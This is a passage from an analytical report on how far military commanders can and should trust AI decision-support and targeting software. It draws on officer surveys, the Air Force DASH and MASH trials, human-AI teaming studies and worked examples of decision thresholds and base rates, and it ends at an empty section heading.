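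Heather Roff and David Danks answered part of the objection in a 2018 article on autonomous weapons in the *Journal of Military Ethics*. They distinguish trust that depends only on how predictable or reliable something is from trust that rests on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. People can have the first kind of trust in any artefact, such as a rifle or a bridge. It is still more than reliance, because a soldier can be willing to stake her life on a rifle she never has to fire. The second kind also lets her expect a sergeant she knows well to act sensibly in a situation neither of them has met before.

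Roff and Danks don't think trust based on predictability is enough for autonomous weapons. They argue that war changes too much for a truly autonomous weapon to be predictable in the way this trust requires. Soldiers would instead have to understand the weapon's values and dispositions, but armed forces' purchasing and training practices gave them no way to do so. Trust based on predictability does suit machines, which answers Baier's objection, but it is weakest in unfamiliar conditions, when a commander may need it most.

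Decision support software is in a somewhat better position, at least where people have written down its priorities. An officer who knows the values that the staff set for each kind of target, and knows that the table lists the fastest strike first, can foresee that the software will favour quick strikes over patient ones, even in a village it has never processed. This is something like understanding the software's values, and it does not require the software to have goodwill. She has no such list for a language model that drafts the justification for a strike, so she would have to infer its tendencies from its earlier output.

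Predictability justifies trust only when the system is predictably right. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict his behaviour, and nobody will risk telling him anything. Software that always undercounts people in crowded towns is also predictable. Staff who know about the error can correct for it, but they shouldn't depend on the raw figure.

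Baier's distinction between trust and reliance still applies to the people behind the software. A company that hides bad test results from a brigade betrays it, and the officers may resent the company in a way that would make no sense towards a program. For the software itself, the objection is mostly to the word "trust", and anyone who dislikes it can substitute "willingness to depend". One danger of the word is that an officer may go from thinking that a tool has been accurate to feeling that it is on the brigade's side, which no record of accuracy could support.

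### What a commander depends on

A commander who trusts a targeting system relies on more than its software. Balis and O'Neill divide this reliance into five "trust points", which cover the system's purpose, data, process and output, and the organisation around it.

Trust in the purpose, called deployment trust, concerns the decision to use AI for a given task at all. Society, the armed force and the individual user each have to accept that use, as do the allies in a coalition. A commander may accept software that sorts drone video but object to software that nominates people for attack. Google employees made a similar judgement in 2018 when they pressured the company into leaving Project Maven.

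The data are harder to test than the hardware or the code, according to Balis and O'Neill, and a capable enemy will try to insert false information or flood the system with irrelevant material. The outdated list of residents in the farmhouse is a failure of data, even if the software processes it correctly.

Process covers how the system turns data into results, as well as the human work that supplies its inputs and uses its outputs. Balis and O'Neill found in 2022 that confidence in decision support systems in British defence was high, partly because the algorithms were fairly simple and partly because the few users had developed them or knew the people who had. Citing Roff and Danks, they describe this as transitive trust, in which a user trusts the developer and extends that trust to the product. A retired French colonel gave them an example that did not involve AI. When the French army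 began packing parachutes by machine, the parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. Requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen machine-packed parachute helped restore that confidence.

The supervisor's jump was persuasive because he shared the danger and had a strong reason to get the packing right. The developers of a targeting tool can't share the danger to a family in a farmhouse in the same way. Few users of a system as widespread as Maven will know any of its developers.

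Trust in a system's output should depend on what the output describes. Balis and O'Neill observe that a headquarters can check data about its own forces, and perhaps about enemy positions, but nobody can reliably determine what the enemy intends. A screen may display "there is a launcher in the orchard" and "the launcher will leave within 25 minutes" in the same way, but the second is a prediction and deserves more caution. They add that commanders have been known to demand new intelligence when the first batch contradicted what they already believed. Commanders who accept the software's output only when it agrees with them are still relying on their own opinion.

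Balis and O'Neill consider the organisation the most difficult layer and arguably the most critical. They mean the whole setting in which people use the system, including command structures, training, culture and leadership. The commander didn't test the classifier or update the building database, and has to assume that somebody competent did. Lee and See cite research showing that people similarly trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, even when they know nothing about the particular engineer. When the Pentagon replaced a language model in Maven, an officer's trust in the new one at first had to depend largely on whoever approved it.

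Balis and O'Neill say that trust in the five layers multiplies, so zero trust in one layer makes overall trust zero. If a commander gave each layer 0.9 out of 1, the product would be 0.59. If one of those scores fell to zero, the average would still be 0.72, but the product would be zero. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured trust on such a scale. Balis and O'Neill also suggest that trust in individual layers may vary as long as overall trust stays positive. This condition is too weak, because five scores of 0.5 give 0.03, which is positive but far too low for choosing targets.

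Multiplication seems more plausible as a description of trustworthiness than of trust. False data can make a recommendation worthless however good the algorithm is, but they reduce a commander's trust only if the commander finds out about them, and Lind hasn't.

### What officers say about trust

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system or observe what they do with it, but both methods have problems. Cohen and colleagues point out that some people asked in a questionnaire how much they trust their team may not count the software as a member, and that telling them to count it may change how they see the software. Behaviour is also ambiguous, because a person may carry out a team's decision for social reasons unrelated to trust. In addition, laboratory studies cannot ethically reproduce the dangers of war.

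The most detailed evidence from senior officers comes from a survey experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train officers who may become generals and admirals (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). His article on the same survey for the Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. He calls it a convenience sample that does not represent the US military as a whole.

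Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Lushenko varied nine attributes at random:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
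- its contribution to the mission
- the regulation that governed it
- which other country had adopted it

After each scenario the officer rated trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the attributes varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected the average rating.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on average trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
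|---|---|
| Highest level of civilian casualties instead of lowest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

The effect of civilian casualties was about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Officers also rated manually operated systems lower than those that shared control between person and machine, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Neither the platform nor the other adopters made a clear difference. Lushenko stresses international oversight, but average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. He also describes the officers as sceptical,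 though most of the averages he reports are above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. The average for the highest level of civilian casualties was below it, at 0.47.

The largest effect may not be about trust. Lushenko told the officers how many civilians and soldiers the technology had killed or saved, then asked whether they trusted it. Trust concerns an uncertain outcome, so a low rating for a system that has already caused mass casualties looks more like disapproval of the result. The effects of precision and autonomy are better evidence, since an officer can know those before a strike. Lushenko also defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but he measured it with a rating and did not require the officers to use anything.

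The results apply only loosely to decision support because the scenarios described a military technology in general. Lushenko presents them as evidence about teamwork on the battlefield in the earlier article and about AI in strategic deliberation in the 2026 one. He argues that officers probably weigh similar factors at every level of war, and invites researchers who doubt this to write scenarios specifically about strategic decisions.

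One of the senior officers surveyed wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable, a standard that tests could measure. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Cadets may be easier to persuade. When Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in officer training at American universities, they reported more trust than the senior officers and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Experiments that record whether people change a decision after receiving advice, as one did with West Point cadets in 2025, come closer than surveys to measuring reliance.

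For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed co-workers at Sonalysts, a company that was designing a simulated environment for research on such teams. Twelve of the 13 people invited completed the survey, all with military backgrounds and experience of command and control. It covered the characteristics of artificial teammates, tasks, communication and ways of measuring performance. The respondents wanted the simulation to make teams work through large amounts of incoming data to reach complex decisions, with several linked teams able to talk, write and meet face to face. Researchers could observe whether people come to trust an artificial teammate under these conditions, but the conditions do not specify what would make it trustworthy.

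McCarthy and colleagues would call a system a teammate only once it can act interdependently with others and coordinate with them while responding to new problems. The brigade's weapon-matching tool falls well short of that. The experts also had trouble describing the team such a system would join. Five of the twelve gave some version of "I don't know" when asked how teams would be structured under the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and forces across all the services.

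## The argument that commanders must trust the system

The officers Lushenko surveyed disagreed about how far they would trust military AI, but many people in defence think commanders must trust it to some degree, or it will be of little use to them. Balis and O'Neill wrote in their RUSI paper that commanders need to "sufficiently trust" a model's inputs, process and outputs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a US military vision in which intelligent machines are "trusted partners" as well as tools. In September 2026 Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference that trust in a system is crucial when there are only seconds to respond to a threat (Barrett 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*).

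The reasoning behind the claim runs roughly like this:

1. Advice helps a commander only if it affects what the commander decides.
2. In combat, nobody can fully check most advice before the time to act runs out.
3. So a commander who wants the benefit of useful advice must often follow it unchecked.
4. Following unchecked advice willingly, when a mistake would be costly, is trust.
5. So a commander and a system can't work as an effective team without trust.

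Lines 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are supposed to follow from them.

### Advice that helps even when nobody follows it

Advice seems useful only if it affects a decision, but it can do that without anyone following it. Suppose a tool that estimates civilian harm shows the warning "building data two years old" beside a farmhouse, and the officer sends the drone round for another look. She doesn't have to believe that the data are wrong, only that a mistake could do more harm than a two-minute delay. She may still want the tool switched on even if nine of its last ten warnings came to nothing and she thinks poorly of it.

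This works only while the warnings add to her own checks. If she stops checking buildings without warnings, she depends on the tool being right when it shows nothing, so she needs to trust it.

A system can also help by suggesting ideas, and an officer doesn't need to trust it to use them if she knows enough to judge them on their merits. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which crews of battle managers worked with new software on simulated problems. One participant, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, although a space asset might do the job without putting the aircraft in danger. He valued software that proposes things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of", according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management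 decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

Software can also supply a rough draft. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley, a writer on the Air Force's public affairs staff, reported that Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen came to the third trial as a sceptic. Nguyen described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a foundation to build on, and said that this increased her trust. She had evidently got some use out of the tools before she trusted them, which suggests that trust can be a result of working with a system rather than a condition for starting.

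### What an officer can check in time

Advice counts as critical only if nobody can fully check it in time, so the claim that nobody can is true by definition for critical decision support. Whether the claim holds for other advice that reaches a headquarters in combat is a factual question, and much of that advice can be fully checked in time.

Some answers take much longer to find than to check. A staff may need an hour to find a route that a convoy can drive on its remaining fuel, but anyone can add up the distances in a minute. One radio call can confirm whether a gun is in the repair shop. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, has argued for starting with narrow uses of AI partly for this reason. In such uses, operators still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and can check the software's work, according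 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

Some faults in the second trial, DASH 2, were easy to spot. In the trial, held in July 2025, software matched weapons to known targets, as the brigade's tool does for the launcher in the orchard. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trial, said that not all the software's options were viable. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software proposed for use in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An experienced operator who knows the forecast will probably reject that option in seconds.

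The number of options makes them difficult to review. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two of the companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. If an officer needed 30 seconds to review each solution, reviewing one company's output from that hour would take more than 50 hours.

No sensible headquarters would try to review all 6,000 options that the software produced for 20 problems, about 300 for each. The software ranked them, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials. An officer who reads only the top three for each problem has 60 to review, which takes half an hour. She can judge those 60 herself, but she has to accept the ranking that selected them, because checking it would mean reading the rest. She will never see a safer option ranked 40th.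 That may not matter much when she needs only one sound option, but it matters a great deal when the options differ in how many civilians they endanger.

With a shorter list, the officer has time to review every option. The general said that the software generated 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Reviewing ten options at 30 seconds each takes five minutes, so the officer would still finish in about a third of the time her crew needed by hand. Thirty seconds is enough to notice that an option uses an infrared weapon in cloud, but far too little to find out who is living in the farmhouse.

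The operator also has to be able to recognise a bad option. The trials included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, and Mucheberger said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. An officer in his position may have plenty of time to read an option for jamming a radar but be unable to tell whether it would work. Cropsey's safeguard depends on the operator's intuition, so it weakens as the software moves into fields the operator doesn't know.

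### Refusing advice that nobody can check

A commander who has no time to check a recommendation still doesn't have to act on it, because the staff can refuse it and use their own plan. The argument therefore also needs the premise that following unchecked advice turns out better on average than doing without it. That depends on how often the software is right and how often the staff are.

The DASH trials offer the most direct evidence on this. So does MASH, a larger trial in May 2026 that joined several of the tools together. The published figures compare quite different things:

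| Trial and figure | What it compares | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: over 6,000 solutions in an hour | Nothing; it is the output of each of two companies' software for about 20 problems | Ohlund, who led the organisers |
| DASH 2: 8 seconds against 16 minutes | Time for software and for operators to generate options | The Space Force general on the organising team |
| DASH 2: accuracy "on par" | Error rates of the software and of people | The organisers |
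| DASH 3: 97% against 48% | Viable options from the best system and from people | The Air Force, which scored the options |
| DASH 3: under 1 minute against about 19 | Time for software and for people to generate courses of action | The organisers |
| MASH: five or six tasks against one | One crew's work with the tool and its work a week earlier without it | A captain in that crew |

Some of the DASH 2 figures are inconsistent. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Ohlund called the software sixteen times as fast. He put the increase in options at thirtyfold, but going from three to ten is a little over threefold. An airman in the trial told DefenseScoop that the unaided process took around 10 minutes, not 16. The figures may well refer to different tasks or outputs.

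The accuracy result matters most to the argument, and it is modest. If software is wrong about as often as people, following it unchecked saves time but doesn't improve the choice. Ohlund estimated that one company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent with a single fix to its algorithm. At 70 percent, about six of the 20 problems would get a recommendation that fails.

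### The 97 percent in DASH 3

In DASH 3, in the autumn of 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action for carrying out an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy ship drifting without power. Of the best system's options, 97 percent were viable, compared with 48 percent of those that people wrote.

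The comparison is between the best machine and people in general. Henley's report gives neither the average across all the systems nor the best crew's score, either of which would allow a fairer comparison. It also omits who the judges were and whether they knew which options came from software. The Air Force did the evaluation itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, and it had an interest in a good result, but this isn't evidence that its judges were unfair.

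Ohlund told Breaking Defense that several conditions worked against the people. The organisers gave them one hour, deliberately put them under stress and set problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, the crews worked with unclassified approximations of the data they knew. Both the people and the machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best system had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

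In the trial's defence, war also brings unfamiliar problems, tired people and too little time, so the 48 percent seems a believable figure for staff in that situation. The trial's preparation is harder to reproduce, because information about an enemy's sudden move would not already be in a normalised spreadsheet, and a company's engineers might not be there to put it into one.

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus of DASH 3. But Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trial, called weather data a key focus, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The fault that the general had picked out in DASH 2 was a failure to allow for cloud. Without realistic weather,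 the simulation was poorly suited to testing whether that fault had been fixed, so the 97 percent figure is probably weak evidence about that kind of error.

Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. He also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. The judges counted an option as "viable" if they thought forces could carry it out and it made tactical sense. A viable option can still send a missile at a farm truck if the planners started with wrong information.

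DASH 3 therefore supports the missing premise for one system, on prepared data, compared with staff who faced a task beyond their ability. In those conditions, a commander with no time to check would have done better to follow the software than the crew. This finding can't be extended to the other systems in the same room, because Henley doesn't give their scores.

### The trials of 2026

MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, linked three functions that the earlier trials had tested one at a time. One tool recommended what could be done about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third built a course of action around each match. Six companies and an Air Force team took part again, and Space Force members joined the crews, as Henley (2026) reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

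Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and that with the tool they completed five or six. By then the crews had practiced for a week while the developers adjusted the software in response to their comments, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the tool as it first arrived. Sochia described the options as accurate. The crews served as the expert evaluators; they understood the work, but they were judging tools they had helped to shape.

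Ohlund told DefenseScoop, for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that analysis of the data was still under way. He said early trends showed much faster decisions and the potential for more viable options, but the published accounts give no viability rate. That rate matters more now that the tools are chained, because an early error can spoil every later step. For example, if three tools are each right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent and uncaught, the whole chain is right about 91 percent of the time. At 70 percent each, the chain is right about 34 percent of the time.

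In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described a later DASH trial in which a member of the Space Force led the crew, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and software measured the process in real time with and without the companies' tools. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the trials now present ambiguous problems in which people must decide "when there is no perfect answer", but gives no figures for speed or viability. Such problems are more like war but harder to score, since two competent judges may disagree about which option is sound. They would therefore give an officer less clear evidence of when the software deserves trust.

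### Who has to be willing

The argument that commanders must trust the system leaves out people who follow its unchecked advice unwillingly. Captain Ruiz, for example, distrusts the weapon-matching tool but follows it under orders. If the tool is usually right, her brigade still gets good options quickly.

Whoever gave Ruiz those orders, though, presumably expected the tool to work. Her case still required trust, but from someone who was willing to make the brigade depend on the software. The argument therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that someone with authority must trust the system, not that every commander who uses it must. This conclusion is also more worrying, because the person who trusts the system may be far from the screen where its mistakes appear.

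Orders also have limits when nobody can enforce them. The War Zone describes DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits in which at least one pilot switched the tool off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. In a case like his, distrust does prevent the software from having any effect. The same article cites the Pentagon's Emil Michael as saying that under 2 percent of the department's three million people used some form of AI in their jobs in 2025. It presents this as a sign that troops may be reluctant, but low use could equally mean that most of them had no suitable tool. The Maven Smart System has gained users quickly since then, but such growth can come from an instruction to install the software as easily as from greater willingness to use it.

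The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for an "AI-first force" and a move from experiments to use across the whole organisation. Leaders can decide to rely on AI this widely before their people are comfortable with it. Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that winning over leaders and operators will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys much of the service's equipment, has been more concerned with whether systems deserve trust. Its new strategy calls for trustworthiness metrics, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*.

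The trust required also depends on how the work is divided between human and computer. Ohlund explained to SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" helps create a decision, while for a human "on the loop" the computer makes all the recommendations, sorts and ranks them, and leaves the person to make some final decisions. Finney said in the same article that a human will always be the final decision-maker. Wanda Jones-Heath, the department's principal cyber adviser, likewise said in October that "the human must always make a decision", according to MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser*. Both arrangements satisfy that rule, but an officer on the loop has to trust the system far more, because she didn't see how the options were developed. Some of the need for trust that people attribute to the speed of war therefore comes from how designers chose to divide the work.

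The Army's cyber command has tried to build trust in AI agents in stages. Its staff check the agents' work daily, retrain them where necessary, and ask whether an agent can do each task alone or a person should still check it. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank said that a human remained in the loop for all the work while the command was learning, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. If that is going as well as he suggests, people and software are working together usefully before anyone has to follow unchecked advice. A headquarters that adopts a targeting tool could do the same in exercises, but it couldn't start doing so when a launcher is about to leave.

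Hiatt's example is the opposite extreme. With drones seconds away, there is no time for any check, and the operator must already believe that the weapon works. But he was speaking mainly of directed-energy weapons, and engineers can measure their effect on drones at a test range. His company also stands to benefit from such confidence. He predicted, too, that people would start inside the loop and end up outside it. When there is no time to consider the advice, the software is close to making the decision, and the argument about advice no longer applies.

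### Tool or teammate

Some people would reject the conclusion simply because it refers to a team. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) want machines to become "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Their survey of research, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, which has co-authors at the US Army's research laboratory, lists trust among the main factors in a team's performance, along with leadership, diversity and a shared understanding of the task and of each member's role. This includes mutual trust, which they link to better communication and adaptability.

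It is hard to see what mutual trust would mean for the DASH software, because a weapon-matching tool has nothing at stake when an officer overrules it. It would also fail McCarthy and colleagues' test for a teammate, as the brigade's tool does. A Canadian participant in DASH 3 spoke of "machine teammates", while the organisers call the products "microservices", small programs that would plug into a larger command system.

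Calling the software a colleague can mislead an officer about what to expect from it. A human colleague who helped choose an infrared weapon would probably mention cloud cover. If the software gives no warning about cloud, an officer who thinks of it as a colleague may assume that the sky is clear or that the cloud doesn't matter. Calling it a tool is less likely to mislead, because people don't usually expect a tool to give unprompted warnings.

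The word "team" still has some merit because it directs attention to the joint result and to what the people contribute. Under this report's working definition, people and software form a team when they work interdependently on one task and each supplies what the other lacks. DASH 2 can meet that definition, since the program supplies hundreds of combinations and the crew supplies the knowledge that clouds block infrared. The software does not need intentions or loyalty to meet it.

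Whether the system is a tool or a teammate matters less to the argument than either side might think. Soldiers depend on rifles and parachutes without regarding them as colleagues, so if commanders need trust to act on advice they haven't checked, they need it whether the advice comes from a tool or a teammate. The distinction does affect the evidence a buyer should ask for. An error rate may be enough for a tool, but anyone who claims to be building a team should show that people and software do better together than either does alone.

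### Whether teams beat the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, though far fewer experiments tested these.

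The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination usually beat both. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made things worse. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. A likely explanation is that people can tell when to overrule a machine if they know the subject well, but otherwise do so at the wrong moments.

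Those experiments used systems that are now several generations old, so their average results are out of date, but their design is still the right one. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) used the same design to test a language model in medicine, with 70 clinicians working on diagnostic cases. The clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82 percent when it gave its opinion after their own assessment. The AI alone scored 90 percent, slightly above the teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software compared its view with the clinician's and pointed out where they disagreed, which may have helped the teams. Unlike military decisions, the written cases did not involve an enemy trying to deceive the decision maker.

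Nothing comparable has come out of the DASH trials. DASH 2 did compare crews with and without software, but its headline numbers mostly describe the software's output. The 97 and 48 percent figures from DASH 3 compare software with people. To learn whether a crew using software does better than either alone, the Air Force would need the same judges to score the crew, the software, and the crew using the software on the same problems.

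The third score could be disappointing. Suppose an officer whose own plans are viable 48 percent of the time works with a system whose plans are viable 97 percent of the time, and she replaces one in five of its plans with her own, chosen more or less at random. The combined rate is 0.8 × 97 plus 0.2 × 48, or about 87 percent. Her distrust has lowered the rate, and this is the best support that the evidence gives to the argument for trust. But if she replaces only the plans that would send an infrared weapon into cloud, and knows what to use instead, the pair can do better than 97 percent. If the system were right less often than she is, following it more willingly would lower the combined rate.

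People may not agree that viability should be maximised. A commentary in War on the Rocks expects the Pentagon's lawyers and compliance officers to define trust through explainability and human oversight, and argues that this would do more to establish who can be blamed than to help win wars. An officer who stops one strike on an occupied farmhouse but wrongly rejects ten sound options leaves the commander with fewer good options. Whether this makes the team less effective depends on how much the commander needed those ten.

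## How much trust is right

Trust in a decision support system should be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the situation at hand. An officer trusts the system too little if she replaces one in five of its plans at random when 97 percent of them are right, and too much if she lets it send an infrared weapon into cloud.

Lee and See use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a US Navy study, measured both as percentages. Operators searched sonar images of the seabed while software circled possible threats. Misuse was the share of false cues they accepted, and disuse was the share of valid cues they rejected. The study treats zero on both as calibrated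 use, but this is a stricter standard than calibrated trust, because someone who trusts 90 percent reliable advice exactly as much as it deserves will still sometimes accept a false cue.

### Right on average and right this time

An officer can know how often a system is right and still not know whether to believe a particular recommendation. Suppose two systems each make 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The first gives every recommendation a confidence score of 80%. The second gives 95% to 80 of them, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which four are right. Both sets of scores are accurate on average, but only the second helps the officer identify the doubtful recommendations.

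Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call an AI's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". They tested its value on 110 people, who watched moving dots, named the most common of four colours, and then saw an AI's answer and confidence score before making a final choice. For four of the five groups, the AI was right 66 percent of the time, and only the quality of its scores varied. People's final accuracy was 67 percent when the scores were unrelated to whether the AI was right, and 78 percent when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The fifth group also reached 78 percent, with an AI that had almost perfect scores but was right only 55 percent of the time. A buyer who compared these systems by accuracy alone could easily have chosen a less useful one.

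The participants could choose only between their own answer and the AI's. Li and Steyvers calculate that good scores don't help a person who is guessing, because that person does best by always following the AI. A commander can also decline to strike, so good scores can help even an officer who has no opinion about the target.

When someone does have an opinion, the best policy in their model is to follow whichever is more likely to be right, the person or the system. That requires people to judge their own reliability well, which is harder when they are tired. Smith and colleagues kept 36 active-duty personnel awake for about 24 hours. With the software's help, they still detected threats about as accurately as before, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

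"High confidence" can refer to a system or to a single recommendation. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment on identifying aircraft, it meant that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. An officer could reasonably trust such an adviser more in general, but she could not tell from the label whether a particular aircraft was unusually hard to identify.

### When to act and when to check

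How likely a recommendation must be to justify a strike depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the strike is right, B the benefit of a right strike and C the cost of a wrong one. Doing nothing counts as zero. The average result of striking is then

pB − (1 − p)C

which is above zero only when

p > C / (B + C).

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, an officer should be at least 90% sure that the launcher is in the orchard before firing. The threshold is 80% if a wrong strike is four times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad. Sending a drone to look requires much less certainty because a wasted flight does far less harm. If that harm is a twentieth of the benefit of a useful flight, a 5% chance that the launcher is there is enough. An officer who is rightly 60% sure should therefore send the drone but not fire the missile.

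The rule also shows the value of good scores. If C is nine times B, the officer whose system scores every recommendation at 80% should never strike on its recommendation alone, because following all 100 would gain her 80B and lose her 180B. With the other system, she could follow the 80 recommendations scored at 95%, gaining 76B from the right ones and losing 36B from the four wrong ones.

She may also be able to check before striking. Suppose that a check always reveals whether the strike is right, and costs K. She then strikes only when the strike is right, so her average result is pB − K. This beats striking unchecked when

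K < (1 − p)C.

At p = 0.97, with C still nine times B, she should check before an attack she would otherwise make if the loss from checking, K, is less than 0.27B. If she would otherwise hold fire, a check is worthwhile when K is less than pB. The two limits meet at the threshold, where a check is worth the most, 0.9B, because that is where she is least sure what to do without one. DASH 3's 97 percent can't simply be used as p, because it measured only viability.

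Much of K usually comes from the risk of losing the target. If the launcher has a 10 percent chance of escaping during two more minutes of watching, the expected loss from the delay is about 0.1B, and she should wait. At 40 percent, the loss rises to about 0.39B, and she should strike. For Major Okafor, whose fusion software is right 99 times in 100, checking is worthwhile only if K is below 0.09B. She has 20 minutes to spare, so her K is almost zero.

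In critical decision support, a full check takes longer than the time available. If the launcher is certain to leave before the check ends, she loses the whole benefit of the strike, just as if she had held fire. She may still have time for a partial check. If it catches half the errors and never rejects a right strike, it is worth half as much as a perfect check, or 0.135B at p = 0.97.

### How a good classifier can be wrong about most of its flags

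The p in these formulas is the probability that a particular strike is right, which can be much lower than a system's advertised accuracy. Suppose the brigade's area contains 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. A classifier finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers (50) | Other vehicles (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 48 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 902 |

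Fewer than half of the 93 flags are right. The classifier still classifies about 95% of all the vehicles correctly, but so would a program that never flagged anything. If the brigade struck every flagged vehicle, it would gain 45B and lose about 432B.

The flags are unreliable because launchers are rare. A small error rate across 950 other vehicles produces about as many flags as a high detection rate across 50 launchers. For 90% of the flags to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false ones from 48 to five. Alternatively, the staff could look for separate evidence. If a second classifier had the same error rates but made unrelated mistakes, about 94% of the vehicles flagged by both would be launchers. But two vision models trained on similar pictures may well mistake the same farm truck for a launcher, so a radio bearing is more likely to add new information.

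The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) use the term in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of software that looks for naval mines. Engineers typically set such software to flag too much because missing a mine is so dangerous. By the threshold rule, this is sensible while a flag only prompts someone to look more closely, but it would be a very bad setting for choosing what to strike.

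Laboratory tests can make mine-detection software's flags look more reliable than they would be at sea. Knocton and colleagues put a mine in half of their images. At the setting with more false alarms, the software found 45 of 50 mines and wrongly flagged 12 of 50 empty images, so 79% of its flags were right. With the same error rates and a mine in only one image in 100, fewer than 4% of its flags would be right. Smith and colleagues report that real operators often search sets of sonar data that contain no threats, where every flag is false.

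Knocton and colleagues also told half of their 70 participants how often to expect false alarms. These participants trusted the software more and were more consistent in how readily they reported mines, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Their trust also did not differ clearly between the settings with more and fewer false alarms, so their higher trust is weak evidence that it was calibrated. Both groups were about 81 or 82 percent accurate with the software, and 84 percent accurate in a later round without it.

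### What a confidence score means

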